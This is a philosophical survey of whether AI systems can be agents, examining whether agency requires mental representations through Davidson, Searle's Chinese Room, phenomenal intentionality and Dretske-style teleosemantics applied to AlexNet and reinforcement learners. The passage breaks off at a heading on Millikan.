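# Theories of mental representation and the agency of AI systems: how much representation does an agent need?

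## The argument that machines lack representations and so cannot act

In philosophy, an agent is something that can act, and agency is the capacity to act or the exercise of that capacity. A cat acts when it stalks a bird, but a fire does not act when it burns a log, even though it changes the log. Philosophers have mostly studied agency in adult human beings, and more recently in animals, organised groups and very simple organisms. Software that drives cars, trades shares and writes programs now raises the question of whether such systems do things or whether things merely happen in them.

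Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, finds two camps on whether artificial systems can be agents. Sceptics think that saying an AI system "does" something is only a manner of speaking, like saying that detergent cleans stains. Believers include much of the field of AI. Its standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines AI as the study of agents of a certain kind, but Wong complains that it never defends the assumption that artificial systems can be agents at all.

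One common argument for the sceptics turns on mental representations, which are, roughly, inner states that stand for something else. It has four steps:

1. Agents must have mental representations.
2. Mental representations require some feature X, such as consciousness, language or a biological history.
3. AI systems lack X.
4. So AI systems are not agents.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the three premises must accept the conclusion. But X is a placeholder that different writers fill differently, so this is a family of arguments more than a single one. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, call the general pattern a "Game of Lacks": a critic names something that ChatGPT lacks, adds that thought or agency needs it, and concludes that ChatGPT lacks thought or agency. They work through eight such games, in which the missing items include a body, the capacity for pleasure,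 internal representations themselves, and "intrinsic intentionality", which is meaning that a system has on its own rather than from the people who interpret it.

Writers often leave X unstated. *AI and World Models* (2026) states flatly that there are no beliefs inside a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-predicting neural network behind chatbots, and that the intelligence lies in how people interpret its output. It adds that a model asked whether it is conscious will accurately deny having awareness. Even if the denial is accurate, it counts against belief only if one already assumes that belief requires consciousness, which is premise 2 with consciousness as X.

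Agency is easily confused with consciousness, intelligence and moral status. To be conscious is to have experiences, and a system might act without having any. Intelligence is skill at solving problems, and a system can have plenty of it without acting. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) give the protein-structure program AlphaFold as an example of AI that only predicts and categorises. A thing has moral status if its interests count for its own sake. James Mattingly and Beba Cibralic take up moral status in their textbook *Machine Agency* only after asking what agency is.

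### Why theories of action bring in representations

Premise 1 comes from a respected body of work that began with Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) and a 1963 paper by Donald Davidson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* divides this work into a standard conception of action and a standard theory of action.

Suppose a woman comes home after dark and turns on the hall light, which alerts a burglar upstairs whom she knows nothing about. She turned on the light intentionally, but she did not alert the burglar intentionally. On the standard conception, alerting the burglar is still something she did, because it is the same event as turning on the light (or, on a rival version, a product of it), and she did that intentionally. The standard conception treats intentional action as basic and everything else a person does as derived from it. It also closely ties acting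 intentionally to acting for a reason.

That leaves open what it is to act for a reason. One answer is the standard theory of action, which holds that behaviour is intentional action when beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way. The woman wanted light and believed that flipping the switch would produce it, and this desire and belief together caused her hand to move.

Davidson's argument that reasons are causes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* sets it out, starts from reasons that people have but do not act on. The woman might also want her neighbour to know that she is home, and know that a lit window would show it, but not flip the switch for that reason. Both belief-desire pairs make the movement sensible, but Davidson held that only one of them explains it, because only one caused it. Philosophers who reject the causal theory have had to find another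 way to tell the two apart.

The phrase "in the right way" is meant to rule out accidents. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope. This wish unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. The wish causes the movement, but he has not let go intentionally. Philosophers have proposed many repairs but have not agreed on one. Many also now treat intentions as distinct from beliefs and desires, since someone can spend months wanting clean teeth and knowing that a dentist would provide them before intending to go.

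Representations come into this account through beliefs and desires. Suppose the bulb has burned out. The woman still flips the switch because she believes that doing so will produce light. No fact about the wiring explains her movement, since flipping the switch does not produce light. The light she wants also does not exist when her hand moves. A theory that explains behaviour by beliefs and desires therefore needs states that can be about what is false or absent, and philosophers usually understand these as mental representations. Anscombe and Davidson also required that the agent be able to combine the contents of these states in reasoning, as premises that lead to a decision.

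This is a good case for premise 1 as applied to people, but it is less clear how far it extends. Anscombe shared the standard conception, but her work became the basis of the main rival to the causal theory, so a philosopher can tie action to reasons without treating inner states as its causes. Wong points to the narrow range of cases behind the theory. Nobody doubted that healthy adults are agents, so philosophers asked which of their movements are actions and seldom asked what makes anything an agent. The standard theory may be best read as an account of one central kind of agency, intentional agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers this as the less demanding reading. The sceptical argument would then show only that AI systems are not *intentional* agents, and they could still have simpler kinds of agency.

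### What a representation is

The most familiar representations are public objects such as maps, diagrams and written sentences. The word is harder to apply to states inside a brain or a computer, and Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, report a marked lack of agreement about its meaning across psychology, neuroscience and AI. This report uses a common and fairly neutral definition, on which a representation is a state of a system that stands for something and so can be correct or incorrect, fulfilled or unfulfilled.

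The content of a representation is what it represents, and its vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries that content. The content of the woman's belief is that flipping the switch will light the hall, and its vehicle is presumably some pattern in her brain. In a computer, the vehicle might be a stored number or a pattern of activity across an artificial neural network. The distinction matters because a researcher can identify a vehicle and trace its effects on later processing without yet knowing what it represents, or whether it represents anything.

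Representations come in two kinds. Descriptive representations, such as beliefs and percepts, represent how things are. Directive representations, such as goals and intentions, represent what is to be done or brought about. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, uses "indicative" and "imperative" for much the same contrast. The burned-out bulb, for example, makes the woman's belief false. This is misrepresentation, in which a representation is wrong about what it stands for. Her desire for light goes unfulfilled, but it is not a misrepresentation.

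List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defines beliefs as representations of what things are like, and desires as representations of a state to be achieved or as rankings of such states. Neither definition mentions experience, speech or ancestry, so a defender of premise 2 needs a further argument that representation requires any of them.

A further condition is needed because a state can be caused by something without representing it. Martínez illustrates this with a deliberately crude theory, held by nobody, on which a state represents whatever causes it. A red wall and a white wall under a hidden red lamp can put a viewer into the same state. On the crude theory, that state would mean "a red wall, or a white wall in red light", and it could never be wrong. The same difficulty arises for the motion-sensitive light switch, which Chai and Railton place at the bottom of the scale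 of agency. If a curtain stirs in a draught and the light comes on, the sensor may have misrepresented a person as being in the room, or it may have responded correctly to movement. Unless something about the device settles which, there is little reason to think its sensor represents a person.

Theories of representation therefore have two jobs, which Martínez separates: identifying which states are representations at all, and specifying what a given representation is about. Premise 2 concerns the first. Researchers broadly agree that river pebbles are not representations and that some activity in the visual parts of the brain probably is. Cognitive scientists dispute the cases in between, including the alarm calls of vervet monkeys and the chemical signalling by which bacteria respond to their own numbers. AI systems are a recent addition to these hard cases.

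### Realism and instrumentalism

Philosophers also disagree about what makes it true that a system has representations. Instrumentalists hold that a system has them if ascribing them predicts its behaviour well. The best-known source of this view is Daniel Dennett, who used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Realists hold that a system has representations only if it has real internal states that play a representing role. For example, if "it wants to protect its queen" predicts a chess program's moves well, and better than any simpler description does, that is enough for an instrumentalist. A realist requires a state inside the program that stands for the threat to the queen and contributes to the choice of move. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, finds the same split in current work on AI agency, where some accounts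 define having a goal by patterns of behaviour and others by internal representations that the system uses in calculation.

The sceptical argument has the most force for realists about mental states. Instrumentalists face no obvious obstacle to ascribing beliefs and desires to artificial systems, and for them a missing internal feature matters only if it affects behaviour. But most defenders of the standard theory of action are realists of some sort, and for them it is far from obvious that artificial systems have the right internal states.

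Wong gives a reason to side partly with the realists. People readily see agency in two-dimensional shapes moving on a screen, as Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found in 1944, so the impression of agency is easily produced. Dennett's test is stricter, since the ascription of agency must capture patterns that other descriptions miss. Even so, Wong argues that people would withdraw the ascription if it turned out that nothing inside the system could plausibly ground it, however well the system had met the behavioural test.

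List takes a position between the two, treating the success of intentional explanations as evidence of real agency but not as what agency consists in. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive, but having the licence is not what makes them able to. On this view, a machine's predictable pursuit of goals is evidence that it has representations, but what researchers find inside it could still be evidence that it does not.

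### What follows from denying each premise

Someone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, and machines look quite different depending on which one goes.

A critic can reject premise 1, that agents need mental representations. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, whom List discusses, argued in 2004 that artificial systems can be agents, even moral agents, without having mental states. But rejecting premise 1 does not by itself show that machines can be agents, since some accounts of agency without representation require a living metabolism instead.

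A critic can accept that agency requires a demanding kind of representation and deny that AI systems lack it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) takes this approach. It examines whether LLMs meet the conditions set by various philosophical theories of representation and, separately, whether they have robust dispositions to act. It finds their behaviour in game environments suggestive of the planning that belief and desire involve. If this is right, some machines have beliefs and desires in much the sense that people do. Whether a system can act then depends on evidence about that system, and the answer may differ between models.

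The usual quick defence of premise 3 is that an LLM only predicts the next word. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this inference the "redescription fallacy". It leaves out the later training that adapts a model to other purposes, and it amounts to treating the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. List adds that a correct account of the low-level algorithm does not rule out a correct account in terms of goals, just as an account of a voter's neurons does not rule out an account of the voter's goals. These replies remove a bad reason for thinking that LLMs lack representations, but they do not show that LLMs have them.

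The remaining option is to deny that representations require whatever machines are said to lack. In *Instrumental Robots*, Köhler (2020) adopts functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role and not by the material that realises it. A state represents that there is beer in the fridge if, among other things, seeing the beer typically causes it and, together with a desire for beer, it leads the person to go to the fridge. Köhler borrows a test for agency from Christian List and Philip Pettit, which requires a system to have states that depict its environment, states that specify how the environment should be, and the capacity to intervene when the two don't match. He applies it to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. The program updates its state as the position on the board changes, plausibly has winning as its aim, and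 processes the two together to choose moves that tend to win.

However, Köhler infers the aim largely from the winning moves, and a realist would want to identify the state that represents it. Köhler also stresses that the conditions are easy to satisfy, and he grants only the modest agency that animals and small children have without being morally responsible for what they do. On this view, agency comes in degrees, and even fairly simple systems can have some. Chai and Railton, who treat representation as one of seven dimensions along which agents vary, see little reason to deny some agency to a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and starts itself when the floor is dusty. Cibralic and Mattingly propose a still more minimal account of representation, on which even a thermostat's use of its thermometer qualifies.

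They reject premise 2 because they think existing accounts of representation are both too demanding and unparsimonious. An account is too demanding if it excludes real agents, as a language requirement would exclude the cat stalking the bird. It is unparsimonious if it includes conditions that don't help explain action, even if every known agent happens to satisfy them.

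## Accounts that require language, consciousness or original meaning

Philosophers have developed detailed arguments about three of the features that machines supposedly lack. Donald Davidson argued that thought requires language. John Searle argued that a computer's symbols have only the meaning that people give them. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality hold that content comes from conscious experience.

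Each of these conditions would exclude more than machines. Four cases help to show how much more: an infant too young to speak, a dog, a company and an LLM. Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose test for agency Köhler applied to AlphaGo Zero, argue that organised groups such as companies can be agents in their own right. Suppose a company's three directors agree to build a factory if, and only if, demand will grow and the site is safe. Ann believes both things, Ben believes only that demand will grow, and Cara believes only that the site is safe. If they vote on each question separately, the answer to both is yes by two votes to one, and the company builds a factory that Ben and Cara think it should not build. The company's view can therefore differ from the view of most of its directors.

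### Davidson's argument that belief requires language

Believing that it is raining, hoping that it will stop and fearing that it won't are propositional attitudes, which are attitudes towards something that can be true or false. In "Rational Animals" (1982), as Ludwig reports in *Triangulation Triangulated* (2011), Davidson argued that the capacity to speak a language and interpret other speakers is both necessary and sufficient for having propositional attitudes. Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, reconstructs the argument that it is necessary:

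1. Any creature with propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. Any creature with beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. Any creature with the concept of belief has a language.
4. So any creature with propositional attitudes has a language.

Davidson defended premise 2 by arguing that a believer must understand that beliefs can be false, and so must understand the difference between how things are and how one takes them to be. He treated surprise as a sign of this understanding, since a surprised person notices that the world is not as they had supposed.

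Davidson's defence of premise 3 rests on what he called triangulation. A child and a teacher both respond to a passing dog, and each also responds to the other's responses. The teacher rewards the child for saying "dog" at the right moments. Many things cause the child to speak, including the dog, the light reaching the child's eyes and the child's nerve activity. Davidson held that the child's word and thought are about the dog because the dog is the cause that child and teacher share. He also held that we get the idea of a world we can be wrong about by comparing our responses with another person's.

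Couto (2022) illustrates two supporting arguments with a dog, Fido, who wags his tail when his owner, the president of the United States, comes home. Fido's behaviour doesn't settle whether he believes that his owner is home, that the president is home or that the tallest man in the neighbourhood is home. A belief about owners and homes also seems to require many other beliefs about them, and Fido cannot show that he has these. Roskies replies that even if thoughts and sentences both have such definite content, it doesn't follow that thought requires language, because something else might have it too. Jerry Fodor, for example, proposed that creatures think in an internal code, a "language of thought", which they need not be able to speak.

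Roskies's main objection is that "the concept of belief" can mean several things, and no single meaning makes the whole argument work. It might mean the full adult concept, which psychologists test by asking whether a child understands that someone else has a false belief. Children usually pass the standard test at about four, but two- and three-year-olds already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed". They evidently have beliefs before they have the full concept, so premise 2 is false on this meaning. Some psychologists think the standard test is too hard because it relies on language and self-control. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon used a test without words and reported signs that 15-month-olds understand false beliefs. Other psychologists dispute this interpretation, but if it is right, infants have the full concept before they have language, and premise 3 is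 false instead.

Davidson's remarks about surprise suggest a more modest concept, only a grasp that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Psychologists look for surprise in infants by measuring how long the infants look at something. In experiments by Karen Wynn, infants of about five months saw a doll, then saw a second doll join it behind a screen. They looked longer when the screen dropped to reveal only one doll. Roskies takes results like this as evidence that surprise does not depend on language. If so, premise 3 is false on the modest meaning too.

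Couto defends Davidson by attributing a weaker conclusion to him. On this reading, Davidson never denied that infants and animals think, and argued only that nobody could confirm that they do. For example, young vervet monkeys make mistakes in their alarm calls and improve after adults appear to correct them, but they may be recognising their errors or only changing their responses. Davidson compared toilet-training a dog to repairing a bathtub so that it doesn't overflow, because both the dog and the tub improve without learning a concept.

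This defence doesn't support the sceptical conclusion, because being unable to confirm that a speechless creature has beliefs does not show that it has none. The defence also sets a very high standard of evidence. Roskies notes that a rash is evidence of Lyme disease even though some people with rashes don't have the disease and some people with the disease have no rash. Sensible behaviour could be evidence of belief in the same way.

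The crux is premise 2. A belief that could not be false would not represent anything. Davidson adds that the believer must *understand* that it can be false. According to Couto, his reason is that only this understanding separates a creature that acts for a reason from one that merely discriminates between things, as a snail or a heat-seeking missile does. That difference is real, but something simpler might account for it. A dog's inner state could be wrong about which tree the cat is in even if the dog has never considered that it could be wrong.

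Davidson proposed his condition for belief in any creature, human or not, but not for representation in general. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation I*, sets out several less demanding uses of "representation". On the least demanding, anything with content is a representation. Neuroscientists also speak of representations of edges in the visual cortex, which belong to a part of the brain and are not anyone's beliefs. Davidson's argument does not apply to any of these, so a sceptic who relies on it must also hold that agents need beliefs in his demanding sense. On a more modest and more plausible view, language may extend what a creature can think about without being necessary for thinking at all. The course notes *Donald Davidson* mention Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that a dog can expect its master to beat it, but cannot expect its master to beat it tomorrow.

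### Searle's Chinese room

Searle published the Chinese Room argument in 1980. He was responding to claims that programs by Roger Schank's team at Yale literally understood the simple restaurant stories they answered questions about. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself alone in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He matches the symbols by shape, as the rulebook directs, and passes out answers that convince the people outside that someone in the room speaks Chinese. Yet he doesn't know which symbol means "hamburger". A computer running the same program does nothing more than he does, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes the thought experiment and the debate that followed.

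In 1984 he set out the wider argument in three premises:

1. Programs are purely formal, which means that they deal with symbols only by their form (syntax).
2. Minds have contents (semantics).
3. Syntax is not the same as semantics and is not enough to produce it.
4. So a program by itself is not enough for a mind.

Philosophers often put the point in terms of intentionality, the property of being about something. The printed word "hamburger" is about hamburgers only because English speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. A hungry person's thought has original intentionality, since it is about a hamburger without anyone having to interpret it. In Searle's view, the symbols in a computer have only derived intentionality, like the printed word.

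According to the systems reply, the man in the room is only one part of a system, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system, including the rulebook and notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and walk out of the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. David Cole and Ned Block deny that he would be the whole system. They think the result would be more like two people in one head, one who knows only English and one who knows only Chinese. If someone asked in Chinese "What did you have for breakfast?", the answer would not draw on Searle's memory of his own breakfast. This makes Searle's own ignorance poor evidence that nothing in the room understands Chinese, though it does not prove that anything does.

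Supporters of the robot reply concede that the Chinese room contains no understanding. They propose putting the computer in a robot with cameras, microphones and arms, so that its symbols can get their content from causal links to things in the world. Searle answered that a camera would only supply more symbols, which the man in the room would receive without knowing that they came from a camera. Fodor objected that even if a causal link that runs through a man in a room is the wrong kind, other kinds might still work. He admitted that nobody knew which kind was right.

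A more basic problem is that Searle's conclusion concerns a program "by itself", which does nothing until a computer runs it. A running computer is a physical system whose states cause other states and often affect things outside it. David Chalmers parodies the argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. Searle's answer was that many different physical systems can run the same program, so a description of the program leaves out the specific biological powers by which brains produce thought. He did not deny that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines. But if the physical details matter, his argument shows only that the right program does not *guarantee* content. To show that a particular computer has no content of its own, Searle would need to say which physical powers produce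 content and why the computer lacks them, and the thought experiment does not establish either.

Representation in general does not require original intentionality, because maps and sentences represent without it. Searle holds that having a mind, whether human or not, does require it. He later linked it to consciousness, writing in 2010 that the Chinese room had shown that programs are not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the 1980 argument does not directly support this. One can hold that a program could create understanding without creating consciousness.

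### Phenomenal intentionality

Other philosophers argue directly for the link with consciousness. They use "phenomenal" for what an experience is like for the person who has it, such as how a red cube looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) distinguishes three versions of the view. On the weak version, some mental states have their content purely because of what they are like, so experiencing a red cube is enough to represent one. On the moderate version, all other content depends at least partly on content of this kind. On the strong version, all content is of this kind. The weak version allows content from other sources, so it does not rule out content in machines. Most defenders of the approach hold the moderate version or something close to it.

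Terence Horgan and John Tienson gave an influential argument in 2002:

1. Experiences such as seeing colours have content that is inseparable from what they are like.
2. Conscious beliefs and desires are like something to have, and what they are like is inseparable from their content.
3. So human mental life is full of content that experience alone determines.

For premise 1, they describe seeing a red pen on a table with a chair behind it. The red looks like the colour of an object, and the object appears to be at a certain place in a room, so the experience is already about a world of objects. They also support premise 2 mainly by closely describing what it is like to think and to want.

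Even if this argument succeeds, it excludes machines only if all content depends in some way on experience and machines have no experience. Introspection can't establish the first claim, because people can introspect only their own conscious states. Defenders of the moderate version propose a condition on representation in general, but the evidence in this argument comes from human minds. They also usually limit their claim to actual mental states, leaving open whether some possible being could represent things without experience.

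The best-known difficulty concerns standing beliefs. A person in dreamless sleep still believes that grass is green, although they are not experiencing or thinking about grass. Searle replied that such a belief is a disposition to have conscious thoughts. Horgan and Tienson hold that it gets its content from its functional relations to conscious states. Uriah Kriegel traces its content to the conscious states of an ideal interpreter, someone who could make perfect sense of the believer. Others, including Angela Mendelovici and David Pitt, deny that standing states have content.

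That last reply makes action harder to explain, since people constantly act on beliefs they are not thinking about. Someone absorbed in conversation can still walk to the kitchen because she knows where it is. Kriegel's reply creates a different problem for anyone who wants to use the theory to deny that machines have mental representations. If a possible interpreter's experience can supply content, a system with no experience of its own might have content too.

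The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Chinese room describes a case that bears more directly on behaviour. Someone asks a man for the sum of 5 and 7. He has the conscious experience of hearing and understanding "10 and 14", but he is in the computational state appropriate to the real question, and he answers "12". His computational state explains his answer, while his experience does not. Horgan and Tienson could deny that experience and function can differ in this way. But if experience always matches function, critics can ask what it adds to the explanation of what he said.

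### The four cases compared

The table applies each account's stated conditions to the four cases. Davidson and Searle gave some of these verdicts themselves, and the others are extrapolations.

| Case | Davidson: does it have beliefs? | Searle: does it have original intentionality? | Moderate phenomenal intentionality: does it have content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant before speech | No, or nobody can confirm it | Yes, because it has a living brain | Yes, if it has experiences |
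| Dog | No, or nobody can confirm it | Probably, for the same reason | Yes, if it has experiences |
| Company | Perhaps, if its members' speech counts as its own | No, only its members do | Only through its members' experiences, unless it has its own |
| Language model | Perhaps on fluency, doubtful on triangulation | No | Not without experience, except perhaps on Kriegel's version |

A simple test of linguistic competence ranks the company and the language model above the infant and the dog. Davidson would not have accepted fluency as enough. He objected to Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart, because he thought only creatures that communicate within a shared world can have thoughts. Akoğlan (2024), in *Dil, Düşünce ve Turing*, describes how little understanding it can take to fool a judge. In a 1991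 contest, a program called PC Therapist convinced five of ten judges that it was human, largely by making whimsical remarks that didn't need to fit together. Akoğlan concludes that language models challenge Davidson's objection but do not overcome it.

The conclusion depends on how much sharing a world involves. When a model discusses a photograph with someone, it responds to both the picture and the person's comments, and a correction can change its next answer. This exchange has at least the basic structure of Davidson's triangle. Davidson could still ask whether the model has recognised a mistake or merely changed its output, but he asked the same of dogs. If that doubt is weak in the case of dogs, a sceptic needs a further reason to think it is strong in the case of language models.

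Schank's team wrote their programs' knowledge by hand, while a language model learns from enormous amounts of text and can explain what a hamburger is. Searle would say that the model's fluency makes no difference and that its explanation has meaning only for its readers. Some philosophers reply that language models acquire content of their own through training. On the phenomenal view, whether a model has such content depends mostly on whether it has experiences, and fluent conversation alone does not settle that. Consciousness might itself consist in causal or informational relations. The phenomenal view would then be compatible with its main rivals, and the claim that machines lack experience would need its own argument.

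The company example tests a different assumption, that a whole cannot have a mental state its parts lack. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium each carry out small calculations for four hours. The next day they learn that together they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. Mickevich's hero concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking. Block later imagined the population of China telephoning one another in the pattern of a brain's firing neurons, and asked whether the population as a whole could be in pain when no individual was. Many people find it hard to believe that it could. But Jack Copeland argues that if no individual in such a group understands Chinese, it does not follow that the whole group doesn't. List and Pettit's case also does not depend on group experience, because the company's decision in the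 factory example explains what it builds whether or not the company has experiences.

Excluding dogs and infants is a more serious problem for Davidson than excluding companies is for Searle or the phenomenal view. Whether companies are agents is controversial, but most people are more confident that a dog chases a cat intentionally than they are of premise 2 of Davidson's argument. A sceptic about machines therefore does better to rely on original intentionality or consciousness than on language. But the case against machines then depends on where their content comes from or whether they have experience, and observers cannot determine either from behaviour alone.

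### Longin's middle ground

Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes treating agency as a matter of degree. He thinks existing definitions admit either too few systems or too many. The narrow definition, which admits too few, comes from the standard theory of action. Longin adds that the content of an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions must be "internal", arising from the system itself, whereas developers supply the content of most computer programs. This is close to Searle's distinction, and Longin cites the Chinese room to support it. He concludes that no current AI system is an agent in the narrow sense.

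Under the broad notion of agency, common in computer science and cognitive science, an agent is anything that initiates interaction with its surroundings in pursuit of a goal. Longin takes his definition from Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, who proposed in 2009 that a minimal agent must be distinct from its environment, actively regulate its interaction with that environment, and do so according to its own norms. A single cell can satisfy these conditions. Barandiaran and colleagues doubted that machines could, but Longin argues that all AI systems do, from hand-written rule systems to neural networks.

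His argument about the third condition is weak. He says that the norms must come from the system itself, but also that AI systems trivially meet the condition because people program them to minimise error or maximise reward. Developers supply those goals. He treats content from developers as the wrong kind when he discusses narrow agency, so he needs to explain why goals from developers are acceptable here.

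Longin places a criterion between the two extremes. It is based on the "minimal theory of mind", which the philosopher Stephen Butterfill and the psychologist Ian Apperly developed to explain how infants and apes keep track of what others believe without a full concept of belief. Suppose an infant watches a woman put a toy in a box and leave, and someone then moves the toy to a basket. The infant only needs to treat her movements as directed at a goal, register where she last encountered the toy and expect her to act as if it were still there. It does not need to think "she falsely believes that the toy is in the box". Longin thinks this involves a minimal kind of intentionality without propositional attitudes. If so, the criterion offers creatures without language a way around Davidson's requirement.

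Longin thinks few AI systems of the time met the criterion. He considers "belief-desire-intention" systems, programs modeled on human practical reasoning that record facts about their surroundings and pursue set goals. They fall short because they do not attribute goals to anything else, though he thinks adding machine learning could change this.

The proposal usefully separates capacities that the narrow notion treats as one, but it is strange to require an agent to track the goals of others. A solitary animal that found food and avoided danger without interpreting other creatures would not qualify, although it would plainly be doing things. Longin wants a scale because people intuitively see different degrees of agency in, for example, a humanoid robot and diagnostic software. But PC Therapist's success with its judges shows how easily superficial behaviour can produce such impressions.

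His scale also keeps internal content as the requirement for its highest level. He says that this content emerges from the system and is in neither its hardware nor its software, but he does not say how it could develop. Without an account of how physical states come to have content, no one can tell whether a machine has reached that level.

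## Accounts based on information and function

Since the 1980s, philosophers including Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan and, more recently, Nicholas Shea have tried to explain in non-mental terms how physical states come to have content. They start from correlations, like the one between smoke and fire, and from functions, like the heart's function of pumping blood. If these are enough, a machine could have content of its own without speech, experience or an interpreter.

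### Information as a change in probability

On a common definition, a state R carries information about a condition F when the probability of F given R differs from the probability of F overall. Smoke carries information about fire because fire is more likely where there is smoke.

Suppose a detector in a frog's visual system responds to small, dark, moving things. Over 1,000 moments, a fly is in front of the frog in 100, a drifting seed in another 100, and neither in the other 800. The detector fires for 90 of the flies and 90 of the seeds, and never otherwise. The probability of a fly is 10% (100/1,000) at any given moment but 50% (90/180) when the detector fires, so the firing carries information about flies.

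The firing of the frog's detector carries as much information about seeds as about flies, since it raises the probability of each from 10% to 50%. If the frog snaps at a seed, its detector seems to have made a mistake, but these probabilities give no reason to count the fly as the right cause and the seed as the wrong one. Choosing the strongest correlation would not help, because the firing correlates more closely with a pattern of light on the frog's retina than with flies, and the light is not food.

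Dretske used a stricter notion called indication. R indicates F only if the probability of F given R is one, provided that certain background conditions hold. In his example, a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door in a neighbourhood where only people ring doorbells. If people start making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels start ringing them, the bell no longer indicates a visitor. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, indication leaves no room for error, since a state that indicates a fly cannot occur without one. The frog's detector indicates only "a fly or a seed", which is true every time it fires. The crude causal theory had the same problem with the red wall and the red lamp.

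### How functions make error possible

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. The most widely held explanation is historical. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts kept animals alive by pumping, and the noise contributed nothing. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, so it fails to meet a standard, although nobody set that standard.

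Theories that derive content from functions of this kind are called teleosemantic. On these theories, a state can be wrong in the way a heart can fail. These functions differ from the causal roles in Köhler's functionalism because a causal role consists of what a state actually tends to do, whereas something can have a historical function that it cannot perform.

### Dretske and the designed device

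For Dretske, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He saw that certain ocean bacteria pose a difficulty. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. The magnets have then misrepresented if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but they have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The history of selection fits both descriptions, because the bacteria found low oxygen by following the field.

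In 1986 Dretske concluded that only a creature able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing could have definite content. If an animal can keep learning new signs of food, its inner state cannot represent any fixed list of those signs. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so the list is fixed after all. By 1988 Dretske required learning only for content that explains behaviour, and therefore for action.

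Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's conditions for action. An internal state must correlate with some feature of the environment. The system must learn to produce a certain output when it is in that state, and it must learn this partly because of the correlation. For example, a bird that pecks at many things finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system already enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. Reward connects that state to pecking because the state correlates with red pellets. Dretske would say that the bird now thinks there are red pellets in front of it, and that this thought controls what it does.

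A thermostat also has an internal state that correlates with the temperature and turns on the heating. But an engineer who knew about the correlation, not the correlation itself, brought about this arrangement, so Dretske argues that the reasons for the wiring are the engineer's. In the bird, its own encounters with pellets brought about the corresponding arrangement. Dretske also excluded the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Natural selection explains why such plants exist, but no individual plant learned to respond to the season.

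Daniel Dennett asked why learning should matter so much when evolution or design can produce the same arrangement. Butlin finds it unsatisfying to answer only that thermostats and plants would count as agents without a learning requirement. A better defence is that learning makes a system partly independent of what its designers knew. But this makes the requirement a matter of degree, because systems can depend more or less on their designers' knowledge.

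In 1993 Dretske wrote that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and nothing artificial does. But engineers can build a system that learns. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, learned to assign photographs to 1,000 categories. For each training photograph, it produced a probability for each category, and an algorithm then adjusted the strengths of its internal connections, called weights, to make the correct label more likely next time. Eventually some internal pattern correlated with pictures of pandas and caused the output "panda". Training kept the weights linking this pattern to that output *because* the pattern correlated with pandas.

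Butlin concludes that AlexNet satisfies Dretske's conditions. People chose the labels it was trained on, but what it learned is still its own, just as what a bird learns is its own even when an experimenter chooses which pellets taste good. Dretske's argument therefore excludes devices whose makers worked out every connection, but not trained networks.

Butlin takes the result as a sign that Dretske's conditions are too weak, since AlexNet pursues no goal. Its label for one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. Reinforcement learning is different. The system's outputs change its situation, it receives numerical rewards, and it learns to maximise its total reward over time. Butlin's example is a program that learned to play Atari games by estimating how much future reward each move would bring. After a move it calculates an error:

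reward + (discount × estimated value of the best next move) − previous estimate

Suppose a move scores nothing but leads to a position from which the best next move is worth an estimated 10 points. If the discount is 0.9 and the program had valued the original move at 2, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, and the program raises its estimate. Over many repetitions, these updates pass credit back from a reward to the earlier moves that made it possible. The program comes to make some moves because of what they lead to, and Butlin proposes this as the missing condition for agency. If he is right, a system can have representational content without being an agent, as AlexNet does.

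### Millikan's producers and consumers

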